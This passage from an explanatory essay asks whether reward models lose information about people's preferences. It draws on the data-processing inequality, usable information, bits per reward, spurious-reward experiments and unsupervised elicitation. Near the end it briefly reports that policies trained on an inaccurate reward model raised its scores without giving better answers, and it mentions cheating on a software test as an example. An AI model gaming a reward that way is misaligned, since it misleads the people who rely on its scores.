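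Without the penalty, the ideal policy produces only the highest-scoring answer. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four answers lead to the same policy as scores of 3, 1, 2 and 0, so the policy does not preserve the order of the lower-scoring answers. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, so it can lose information in the second step with or without a penalty.

Swamy and colleagues first work out when using a reward model makes no difference to the trained policy. A policy's log-probabilities, summed over the words of an answer, give a score, so every policy can also serve as a reward model. If the reward models allowed are exactly the ones that policies can represent in this way, and both steps reach their exact optimum, two-step training returns the same policies as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons. With a KL penalty, the two-step method matches DPO, provided the best-fitting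 policies are also among those that the language model can represent. Two-step training can therefore drop a distinction that direct training would keep only if at least one of these conditions fails. The first condition clearly fails when a reward model that scores only length is paired with a full language model, because the policy can represent a preference for candour that the reward model can't.

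How much information reaches the reward model also depends on which answers people compare. Qiu and colleagues built two kinds of dataset, each with about 20,000 comparisons. In one, the model wrote every answer independently. In the other, answers branched from shared openings. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained policies against it. Policies from the branching data won 65% of head-to-head comparisons with policies from the independent data on average, ranging from 58% in summarising dialogues to 74% in general conversation. This is consistent with the branching comparisons passing more information to the reward model. But the evidence is only indirect, because GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers in the datasets and judged the policies, and a win rate isn't a measure of the information in the reward model's scores.

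### How much people can convey

Information can also be lost before anyone trains a reward model. Two single-author preprints apply the data-processing inequality to all the information people convey through feedback. If the comparisons carry little information about V, DPO faces the same limit as RLHF, and replacing the reward model would not help. Neither preprint measures the gap between I(V;D) and I(V;R), which is the loss attributed to reward models in the information-loss argument.

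One of them is Cao's. Each link in its chain from people's wants to their feedback has a capacity, which is the most information it can pass on. The data-processing inequality limits the whole chain to the smaller of the two capacities. A rater may have a detailed opinion of an answer, but if the interface offers only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, each response conveys at most 1 bit. Putting the capacity of the whole chain, C, in place of the mutual information turns Cao's lower bound on the expected loss into

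(ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M).

Suppose people might want any of 1,024 different things, all equally likely, and their feedback can convey at most 4 bits. Set ε = 0 and Δ = 1, so that the right action has a loss of 0 and any wrong one has a loss of 1. In bits, log M is 10 and log 2 is 1. The lower bound on the error rate is 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5, so no learner can be right more than half the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% would require a capacity of at least 8 bits.

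Like the 0.19, this is the best any channel of that capacity could allow. If the 4 bits sort the 1,024 possibilities into 16 equal groups, the right group contains 64 of them, and the best guess among those 64 is wrong 98% of the time.

Cao notes that the bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, and concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome it. This is because the learner in Cao's set-up receives one feedback signal for each target. Examples with other targets can teach it to interpret such signals better, but they contain no new information about the current target. A reward model, by contrast, usually learns from many comparisons that reflect the same preferences. Three independent signals of 4 bits each could convey up to 12 bits, enough to identify one possibility in 1,024, and the bound would drop to 0. The theorem still holds if the whole dataset is treated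 as one signal, but the capacity of that signal can grow with every comparison.

More labels help only if they don't all omit the same information. If a friend who misreads a covered coin one time in ten takes three independent looks, the majority answer is wrong less than 3% of the time. But if an evaluator's log never shows hidden failures, even a million reviews would give no information about which installations had them.

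The proof also assumes that the context, such as the prompt, carries no information about which target is the true one, a condition similar to the one on W0. If the context narrowed the 1,024 possibilities to 32, the bound with 4 bits of feedback would be 1 − 5/5 = 0.

Cao also gives an upper bound on the loss, which would guarantee that a trained model does reasonably well. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the true loss to the training loss plus a penalty for how far training has moved the model from a starting distribution fixed in advance. Cao limits that movement, on average, to the capacity C for each training example plus some further terms. The penalty can then be as large as √(C/2) however many examples there are, with C measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For a capacity of 4 bits, that is 1.18. The loss in this theory never exceeds 1, so a bound that large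 guarantees nothing. A model that moved much less than the capacity allows could still have a useful guarantee, but it would come from the small movement rather than from the capacity limit.

None of these figures describes real feedback. Cao does not measure a capacity, and lists doing so among the work that remains.

### Does lost information guarantee errors?

The other preprint, *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026), makes the stronger claim that any learner relying on human supervision has an error floor whenever that supervision does not fully capture the target. More data, larger models and better optimisation would not remove that floor.

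In the main theorem, γ is the gap between the lowest true loss among the predictors that best fit the human signals and the lowest true loss of any predictor. Assumption 3 is that γ is greater than 0, and the conclusion is that the learner's excess loss ends up at γ or more. The existence of a floor is therefore an assumption. The proof shows that a learner whose fit to the human signals gets ever closer to the best possible cannot fall below that floor in the limit. It uses neither the data-processing inequality nor the separate assumption that everything the learner finds out about the target comes from people.

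Losing information does not always make γ positive either. Suppose raters choose between the right and wrong doses of a medicine, and pick the wrong one 10% of the time, at random. If each dose was equally likely to be right beforehand, a judgement leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which dose is right. But the predictor that agrees with the raters most often always picks the right dose, so γ is 0. Random errors like these average out, but errors caused by a false belief that the raters share would not.

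Rodriguez Dominguez also presents a version based directly on information, in which the chain runs from the correct answer, through the human signal, to the trained model's parameters. The data-processing inequality limits how many bits the parameters can carry about the correct answer. Rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to reproduce something to a given accuracy, then turns this limit into a minimum error.

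The difficulty is that a predictor also receives the question as input. For example, a model that classifies numbers as even or odd can answer every question correctly with a fixed rule about the last digit. If half the numbers are even, the argument requires the model's parameters to carry 1 bit about whether the next number will be even, but parameters that encode this rule carry 0. The missing bit comes from the number itself. The problem disappears if the uncertain quantity is the rule that the learner has to discover, as V is in V → D → R → Π, instead of the answer to a single question.

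A further theorem, about RLHF itself, adds a bias to each policy's true value. According to the theorem, if the bias is not the same for every policy, the policy that looks best to people must be worse than the truly best one. A small bias gives a counterexample. If the right dose has a value of 1, the wrong dose has a value of 0, and raters' bias adds 0.5 to the wrong dose, the right dose still wins by 1 to 0.5. The policy that maximises the biased value therefore always gives the right dose and loses no true value.

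The version that holds up best assumes a more specific kind of loss, in which two different targets would lead people to give the same signals with the same probabilities. A learner that depends on those signals cannot tell which target is true. If one target has probability p and the other 1 − p, the learner's error rate is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. The two users who both want short answers but differ on candour are an example, with the scores in place of the human signals. Each user is equally likely, so p is one half and the true minimum error is 0.5, which Fano's inequality could not reach.

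Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that the floor can fall or vanish when the learner also gets signals that don't come from people, such as the results of running code.

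## Can computation make up for lost information?

Mutual information measures what someone with unlimited time and computing power could learn from data. People and training runs have limited amounts of both. Several researchers therefore argue that computation can create information in a sense that matters for machine learning, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information.

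### Ciphers and usable information

Suppose a woman has an encrypted letter and its key, but no computer, and deciphering the letter by hand would take her a year. The ciphertext and key determine the plaintext, so giving her the plaintext adds 0 bits of information, but it saves her a year of work.

With some ciphers, she would not need the key. In RSA, a widely used system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it quickly. The published key determines the private key, but ordinary computers would take far too long to work it out. The ciphertext therefore has the same mutual information with any fact about the message as the plaintext does. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the general rule that a one-to-one transformation leaves mutual information unchanged.

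Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that does change when someone decrypts the letter. It depends on a set F of prediction rules, which are the rules that a particular reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an observation x and gives a probability to every possible value y of whatever the reader wants to predict. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in F:

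H_F(Y|X) = min over f in F of E[−log₂ f\[x\](y)].

H_F(Y) is the same quantity when the rules receive no observation. Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues call this V-information, but their V is the set of rules and is unrelated to the target preferences. They require that the reader can always ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative on average. It can still be negative in a single case, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains happens when a model would have predicted better without the input.

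A one-bit cipher shows how computation raises usable information. A general will either attack or wait, with equal probability. A clerk tosses a coin to choose the key, then sends the plan unchanged for heads and reversed for tails. Suppose a reader has both the message and the key but can only use rules that depend on one of them. The message is equally likely to read "attack" whatever the plan is, and the key is only a coin toss, so the reader's best prediction is fifty-fifty and the usable information is 0 bits. If someone uses the key to decode the message and replaces the message with the result, the same reader can predict the plan with certainty. Decoding raises the usable information to 1 bit, while the mutual information between the plan and what the reader has stays at 1 bit throughout.

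This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the theorem is about a different quantity. The two are closely related, however. If F contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller F that still contains the correct blind guess, such as fifty-fifty for a fair coin, H_F(Y) equals H(Y). No rule can reduce the remaining uncertainty below H(Y|X), so usable information cannot exceed mutual information. For any processing step t that uses only X, it follows that

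I_F(t(X) → Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Computation can raise the left-hand side, but only as far as the limit on the right.

### What AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a learner with limited time can extract from data, without fixing in advance what the learner wants to predict. One motivating case is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules of chess and the program's training algorithm both have short descriptions, so standard information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues consider plainly wrong.

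Their measure splits data into pattern and noise. Consider all the programs P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the chosen program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Both depend on T, because a learner with more time may find patterns in what looked like noise.

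Deterministic computation can increase either time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's ordinary entropy is still k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to n. Its epiplexity stays close to a small constant because a fast learner finds no pattern in it.

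Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to produce both patterns and noise. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updated every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row determines the final row, so the ordinary conditional entropy of the final row given the starting row is 0 under any rule. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving on rule 54 with more computation, and this rule produced the most epiplexity of the three.

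Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity does not depend on whether the patterns are relevant to a particular task, which limits its use in studying lost preferences. AlphaZero needed only computation to find good chess moves because the rules of chess determine which moves are good. But no amount of self-play would reveal whether Ann would rather watch a wild attack or a quiet endgame, because her preference does not follow from the rules.

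### Who supplies the processing step?

Usable information assumes that the reader has already found the best rule in F. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop that assumption. Their reader is an agent that starts with some beliefs, updates them on a limited amount of data, and predicts from the result. The information that A gives the agent about B is the fall in its average surprise:

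I_agent(A → B | data) = H_agent(B | data) − H_agent(B | A, data).

The averages use the true frequencies, so the measure penalises mistaken beliefs. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the agent believes they match two times in three. Seeing one coin raises its average surprise about the other from 1 bit to about 1.08 bits, so the observation is worth about −0.08 bits.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure. Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample is like a help desk where the number of calls in an hour varies around an average of θ, and the manager brings in extra staff with probability σ(calls − θ). The agent knows this formula but not θ, so if it hears only that there were 12 calls, it cannot tell whether the hour was busy. If someone subtracts θ and reports that there were two calls more than average, the agent can calculate the exact probability.

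In a blog post, Nottingham replies that information enters through the choice of processing step. The agent did not know θ, but whoever did the subtraction must have known it. This answers the help-desk case, because the inequality covers only processing based on the number of calls alone, and the subtraction also uses θ. Pimentel and Cotterell's own results fit this reading. If the agent's initial beliefs allow for the truth, then with unlimited data it learns θ and their measure converges to mutual information.

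Nottingham makes the same point about BERT, a pretrained language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. Pimentel and Cotterell point out that these numbers contain no more information about a task than the original sentence, although they are much easier for other models to use. But BERT learned to produce them from a vast amount of text, which the inequality does not include.

Nottingham's argument is weaker for encryption. She says that someone who tries every possible decryption cannot recognise the right one without knowing something about the message's language. In the simplest form of RSA, a reader can check a guess by encrypting it with the published key and comparing the result with the ciphertext. Trying every guess this way takes an enormous amount of time but no knowledge of the language. Nottingham also counts knowing how to decrypt as information, but the procedure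 is the same whatever the message says, so it reveals nothing about the message. She says she is highly uncertain and has no training in the field.

A processing step can therefore help by doing computation that the reader lacks the resources to do, or by adding knowledge from another source, such as the initial weights. Only the added knowledge can raise the mutual information with the target preferences.

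### Obscure and missing distinctions

A reward model can encode a preference so obscurely that it resembles the general's plan. In an example with the four kinds of user who differ on length and candour, two reward models each give points only for length and for bullet points. The table shows how many more points a short answer gets than a long one, and an answer with bullet points than one without.

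| User wants | Short over long, both models | Bullets over none, model A | Bullets over none, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, candid | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Short, flattering | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Long, candid | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Long, flattering | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Neither of model A's columns alone is enough to tell whether a user wants candour. A score of +1 for bullet points, for example, could come from a user who wants short, candid answers or from one who wants long, flattering ones. But multiplying model A's two numbers gives +1 for every user who wants candour and −1 for every user who wants flattery. For a reader who can only look at one number at a time, this raises the usable information about candour from 0 bits to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding holds a lot of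 information but little that a simple predictor can use.

With model B, the product is 0 for everyone. Like the original length-only reward model, model B gives identical scores for users who differ only in their taste for candour, so no amount of computation can recover that taste from the scores. Xu and colleagues similarly prove that, under their measure, the usable information between two independent variables is 0 for every choice of F.

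Even with model A, ordinary reward training would not make the assistant more candid for the users who want it. The policy for a user who wants short, candid answers learns to write short answers with bullet points, because those score highest. Candid and flattering answers of the same length and format still get the same score. The finished policy carries the missing bit, since anyone with the table could work out the user's taste for candour from the length and format of its answers. But the policy was trained only to maximise its score, which doesn't require inferring that taste.

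Decoding them also requires the table. A training run for one user uses only that user's scores, which don't show that a product of +1 means candour. Someone would have to learn this from other users whose tastes were already known, which is the kind of outside knowledge that Nottingham has in mind. Mutual information and usable information don't account for having to learn this, because they assume that whoever reads the scores already knows how they vary with people's preferences. Pimentel and Cotterell's measure does, so an agent with no data on other users, and no prior reason to connect the product with candour, gets 0 bits about candour from model A.

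Reward training does perform another kind of computation, which is searching for high-scoring answers. A reward model determines which answer to a prompt scores highest, just as the rules of chess determine the best move, but finding that answer can take a long search. The search adds no information about people's preferences, but it can make a large difference to how well the policy writes.

### Better summaries from less information

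Experiments by Swamy and colleagues suggest that the search can more than make up for the information lost in fitting a reward model. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter language models to summarise text, using the same set of human comparisons throughout. Some models learned directly from the comparisons through DPO. For the online runs, they first fitted a reward model to the comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new pair. Both methods used the same loss function and training settings. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat ones written by people.

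| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, before any training on comparisons | 26.2% |
| DPO, one pass through the comparisons | 49.7% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| Online, starting from the reference policy | 56.1% |
| Online, starting from the one-pass DPO policy | 59.3% |

The policy that reached 59.3% had already trained on the comparisons, so they influenced it both directly and through the reward model. The run that reached 56.1% is a cleaner test because the comparisons affected it only through the reward model's rankings. It still beat both DPO policies.

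GPT-4o's particular preferences are unlikely to be the only reason for the higher score. Swamy and colleagues also evaluated the policies on the training objective itself, which combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the reference policy, and online training still did better. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run raised its win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, so the policies did not simply need more training.

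Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn than complicated ones, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that do best under some fairly simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. In their example of a maze, learning to recognise a good route requires learning only that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, while learning to walk the maze requires evidence about which way to turn at every point.

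This explanation predicts that online training should help less when writing is about as simple as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, using comparisons from GPT-4o because no human ones existed. Online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, whereas for full summaries it raised the rate from 49.7% to 59.3%. Online training still gained 8.4 points on full-length summaries when GPT-4o supplied the comparisons, so the switch to GPT-4o does not explain the difference. Online training did not help at all in another test, where the score counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A reward model for this task would have to memorise the references, and memorising them would also be enough to write the best summary.

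These results support the explanation but do not establish it. Swamy and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis that they failed to falsify, and all of these tests used summarisation. The explanation also assumes that what people want from a summary is fairly simple, and this assumption does not come from the comparisons. If it is correct, a training method that favours simple reward models starts with a useful bias. If people's preferences are complicated, the same bias could lead the method to leave out something they care about.

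The data-processing inequality limits how much information a policy can carry. The limit for a policy trained on a reward model's scores is no higher than the limit for one trained directly on the comparisons. But a policy may carry less than its limit, so the inequality does not predict which method will do better. For example, a policy trained directly on comparisons that contain 2 bits might pick up only 0.5 bits, while one trained on a reward model that contains 1 bit might pick up 0.9.

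The inequality can therefore only rule out particular results, such as an assistant learning Ann's taste for candour from scores that would have been the same if she preferred flattery. It does not rank training methods. Training against a reward model that ignored factual errors could still produce better summaries than DPO on average, if readers care mostly about clarity and coverage. More search against the model's scores would improve those qualities, but the scores would not favour a true summary over an equally clear false one.

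## What can a pretrained policy supply that the reward does not?

A policy starts reward training with weights, W0, that were already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including reviews, arguments, apologies and advice columns. People's preferences shaped that writing, so W0 can carry information about those preferences that the reward model lacks. This is the main gap in the information-loss argument.

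### The corrected bound

As in the analysis of the training loop, the final policy can carry no more information about V than the reward model, the initial weights and the training noise carry together. If the noise is independent of everything else, the chain rule gives

I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R) + I(V;W0|R).

The information-loss argument leaves out I(V;W0|R), the number of bits that the initial weights add about V for someone who already has the scores.

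In the length-and-candour example, I(V;R) is 1 bit, all of it about length. Suppose W0 leans towards either candour or flattery, and this lean matches the true preference 90% of the time, whatever the preferred length. As in the covered-coin example, a signal that is wrong one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits, so the ceiling on the policy's information rises from 1 bit to about 1.53. A policy that followed the scores on length and the lean on candour would get both right 90% of the time, compared with 50% using the scores alone.

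If W0 were instead biased towards the correct length, it would add nothing, because the scores already contain that information. This is why the extra term is conditional on R.

The 90% figure does not determine how much information W0 carries about V. Suppose V is whether the people of some country generally prefer candour or flattery, and the developer considers the two equally likely. If those people had the opposite taste, they would have written different letters and reviews, and a model pretrained on that writing would probably lean the other way. W0 then depends on V and can carry 0.53 bits about it. Now suppose V is the taste of one user, and the developer already knows that 90% of users want candour. A candid model again suits 90% of them, but W0 carries 0 bits about V because every user gets the same weights.

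Because of W0, a policy can even carry more information about V than the comparisons did. In the Pell Grant example, the comparisons showed that one rater in five disagreed with the rest but not how much was at stake for that person. Pretraining text may well include students describing what losing a grant would do to them.

### How little a reward can carry

Reward training adds few bits compared with training on text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, derives a limit for policy-gradient methods, the reinforcement-learning algorithms that developers usually apply to language models. After the policy writes an answer, such an algorithm works out the direction S in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. It then multiplies S by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. S depends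 on the answer and the current weights but not on the reward function. For someone who knows the training so far, the update G can therefore reveal something about the reward function R only through the advantage:

I(G;R|history) ≤ H(advantage).

An advantage with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, the limit is roughly 1 bit per answer, whatever the answer's length or the model's size.

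In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) count the bits in a similar way. If the policy writes k answers to a prompt and each gets a reward of 0 or 1, the rewards carry at most k bits, and fewer when the outcome is predictable. A policy that succeeds one time in a hundred gets about 0.08 bits per answer, and one that never succeeds gets none.

At 1 bit per answer, these limits are small. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which allows at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million answers, which allows at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. A written demonstration can contain about 1 bit per token (a word or part of a word), so a single long one may hold a thousand bits. Thinking Machines cautions that the limit of 1 bit per answer may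 apply only to policy-gradient methods, since other algorithms could also learn from what they observe along the way.

A reward model's scores are finer-grained than a mark of right or wrong. A score with 256 possible levels could carry up to 8 bits about the reward function. But the scores can't provide more information about V than the reward function contains. A reward model that records only whether the user prefers short or long answers supplies at most 1 bit about V, even after scoring a million answers.

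Both groups tested whether such training needs so little capacity. Thinking Machines used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights. On maths problems, the smallest standard version, with about 3 million added weights for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, worked as well as training every weight. Morris and colleagues used a far smaller added set to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions.

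| Numbers trained | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The gains in the table may be overstated, because elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training. In a separate run on harder problems, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

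The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, just enough to store the alphabet as plain text. Anyone with the original model and the fixed parts of the added set could rebuild the trained policy from those 26 bytes. Instructions for solving word problems would not fit in that space, so nearly all of the ability to solve them must already have been in W0. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer. They warn that their results cover only maths, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well.

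### How a few bits can select a behaviour

Suppose a pretrained model can write letters in 1,024 equally likely styles. Choosing one takes 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no answers. Describing that style to someone who had never read a letter would take far more. In general, selecting a behaviour that a policy already shows with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A policy that gives candid answers one time in eight needs 3 bits to become reliably candid. A behaviour with a probability of 2^(−1000) would need 1,000 bits, and no realistic training run would produce an example to reward.

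*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, uses this idea to explain why reinforcement learning can improve a language model within tens of steps. Earlier programs that learned Atari games from scratch needed millions of hours of play because they had to learn everything from rewards. A pretrained model may be only a few bits away from the desired behaviour. The post adds that every bit of reward concerns the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text is unrelated to any particular task. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that, over many sampled answers, the features that go with high rewards get stronger while the effects of unrelated features cancel out.

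This efficiency helps only with preferences that the reward reflects. The blog post sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong in a footnote. If a reward model scores only length, candour is unrelated to the reward. Candid answers score above average as often as flattering ones, so the updates towards and away from candour cancel out. A few bits of information would be enough to select candid answers, but this reward model does not provide them.

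### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can improve when the rewards carry no useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. They kept the training settings the same and changed what earned a reward. To reward wrong answers, they trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

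| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers can still be informative. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the model could earn the reward only by producing a readable final answer. Rewards assigned by coin toss, however, carry no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from what W0 already contained and from how GRPO changes a policy.

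W0 already had a habit of writing Python code to work through problems, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Under coin-toss rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

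The switch to code accounts for only part of the improvement. Even if every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points. Shao and colleagues mention avoiding repetition as another habit that training may have strengthened. They also found that when training instead rewarded correct answers, code use rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose.

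Coin-toss rewards can strengthen a habit even though the pushes for and against it should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that stops GRPO from pushing a word's probability any further in the same direction once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops the upward pushes. The downward pushes stop at 72%. On balance, words the model already favours become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, coin-toss rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

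Llama and OLMo models had different habits, and they mostly stayed level or got worse under the same uninformative rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it, so strengthening its habit of writing code would not help.

Several later papers question what the Qwen results mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to data contamination, in which a model has already trained on the test questions. Some of Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On competition problems written after the models' training data ended, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

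*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and identifies layers where the switch takes place. It identifies memorised questions as those the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, but a change from prose to code could produce the same pattern without any memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses datasets that are not among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how widely a policy spreads its probability.

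Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to weak baselines in this research and argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. The choice of prompt matters a great deal, because Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise the original model's score. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they write that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

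In all these explanations, the improvement comes from something already in W0, whether a habit of writing code or a store of memorised answers. But the experiment does not show that W0 contains people's preferences, because the right answer to a maths problem follows from the question, just as the best chess move follows from the rules.

### Training without outside labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, come closer to testing preferences. Their method takes a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled examples, such as pairs of answers with the claim that the first is more helpful and harmless. It then searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, by maximising

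α · Σ log P(label of each example, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α is a weight. The sum is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model can pick up from the other examples. Subtracting contradictions keeps the search from giving every example the same label. For instance, suppose the examples compare lying with honesty, and cheating on a software test with writing correct code. Labels that call honesty and correct code more harmless support each other, while labels that favour honesty and cheating do not.

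The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the total and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape a bad start. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for the maths task and the 70-billion-parameter model for questions of truth and helpfulness.

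| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The outside labels were the correct answers, except in the helpfulness task, where each label was one person's judgement. That task is the most relevant to the information-loss argument because it concerns what people prefer. In testing, the researchers treated the majority view of four people as the right answer, which favours shared preferences over those that only some people hold. So the result suggests that the pretrained model held at least as much usable information about common preferences as roughly 2,000 individual judgements could provide.

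Wen and colleagues also applied a version of the method to Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels and an assistant on the reward model's scores. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with a reward model based on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Another reward model, the one used for Claude 4 Opus, judged both assistants, so the comparison does not show that people would have liked them equally.

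Although the method uses no outside labels, people's judgements still enter through the pretraining text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, therefore calls the process unsupervised in itself but semi-supervised as part of the full training pipeline. The method's own labels turn information already in W0 into a form that a reward model can use, without adding anything to I(V;W0) in the corrected bound.

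Wen and colleagues designed one further task to make their own method fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the preferred one, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model could tell which poem mentioned the sun, but nothing in its weights linked that difference to this person's taste.

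### One reward model, different policies

W0 also affects how much a policy can learn from the scores it receives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers:

variance = average of (score − average score)².

If a policy's likely answers all get about the same score, the scores provide little signal for training. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance of these scores falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3).

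Suppose a reward model scores candid answers 1 and flattering ones 0. The reward variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a policy that is candid half the time, and about 0.001 for one that is candid one time in a thousand. Other things being equal, the theorem's minimum training time is about six times as long for the rarely candid policy. If the reward model gives both kinds of answer the same score and nothing else affects the score, the variance is 0 for both policies and neither learns anything.

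The best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes the answer one model scores highly learns very slowly from that model but quickly from the other. The proof uses simplified policies that can adjust the probability of every answer separately.

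To check this on real language models, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with each of four public reward models. The reward models scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, a test of how well they rank answers. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The reward model that led to the best results depended on the starting policy and was not always the most accurate one. The least accurate one produced the highest reward variance for every policy, but the policies mostly learned to raise its scores without giving better answers.

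In another experiment, Razin and colleagues altered a perfectly accurate reward model so that it kept the same ranking but gave answers more similar scores. A Pythia model improved more slowly with it than with reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the Pythia model's own answers. The experiment measured how fast the policy improved over a few passes through the prompts, so a policy that learns slowly from a reward model might still learn the same preferences eventually. But in a training run of realistic length, a policy that rarely writes the answers that would reveal a preference may never learn it, even if the reward model records it.

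### Preferences that pretraining does not supply

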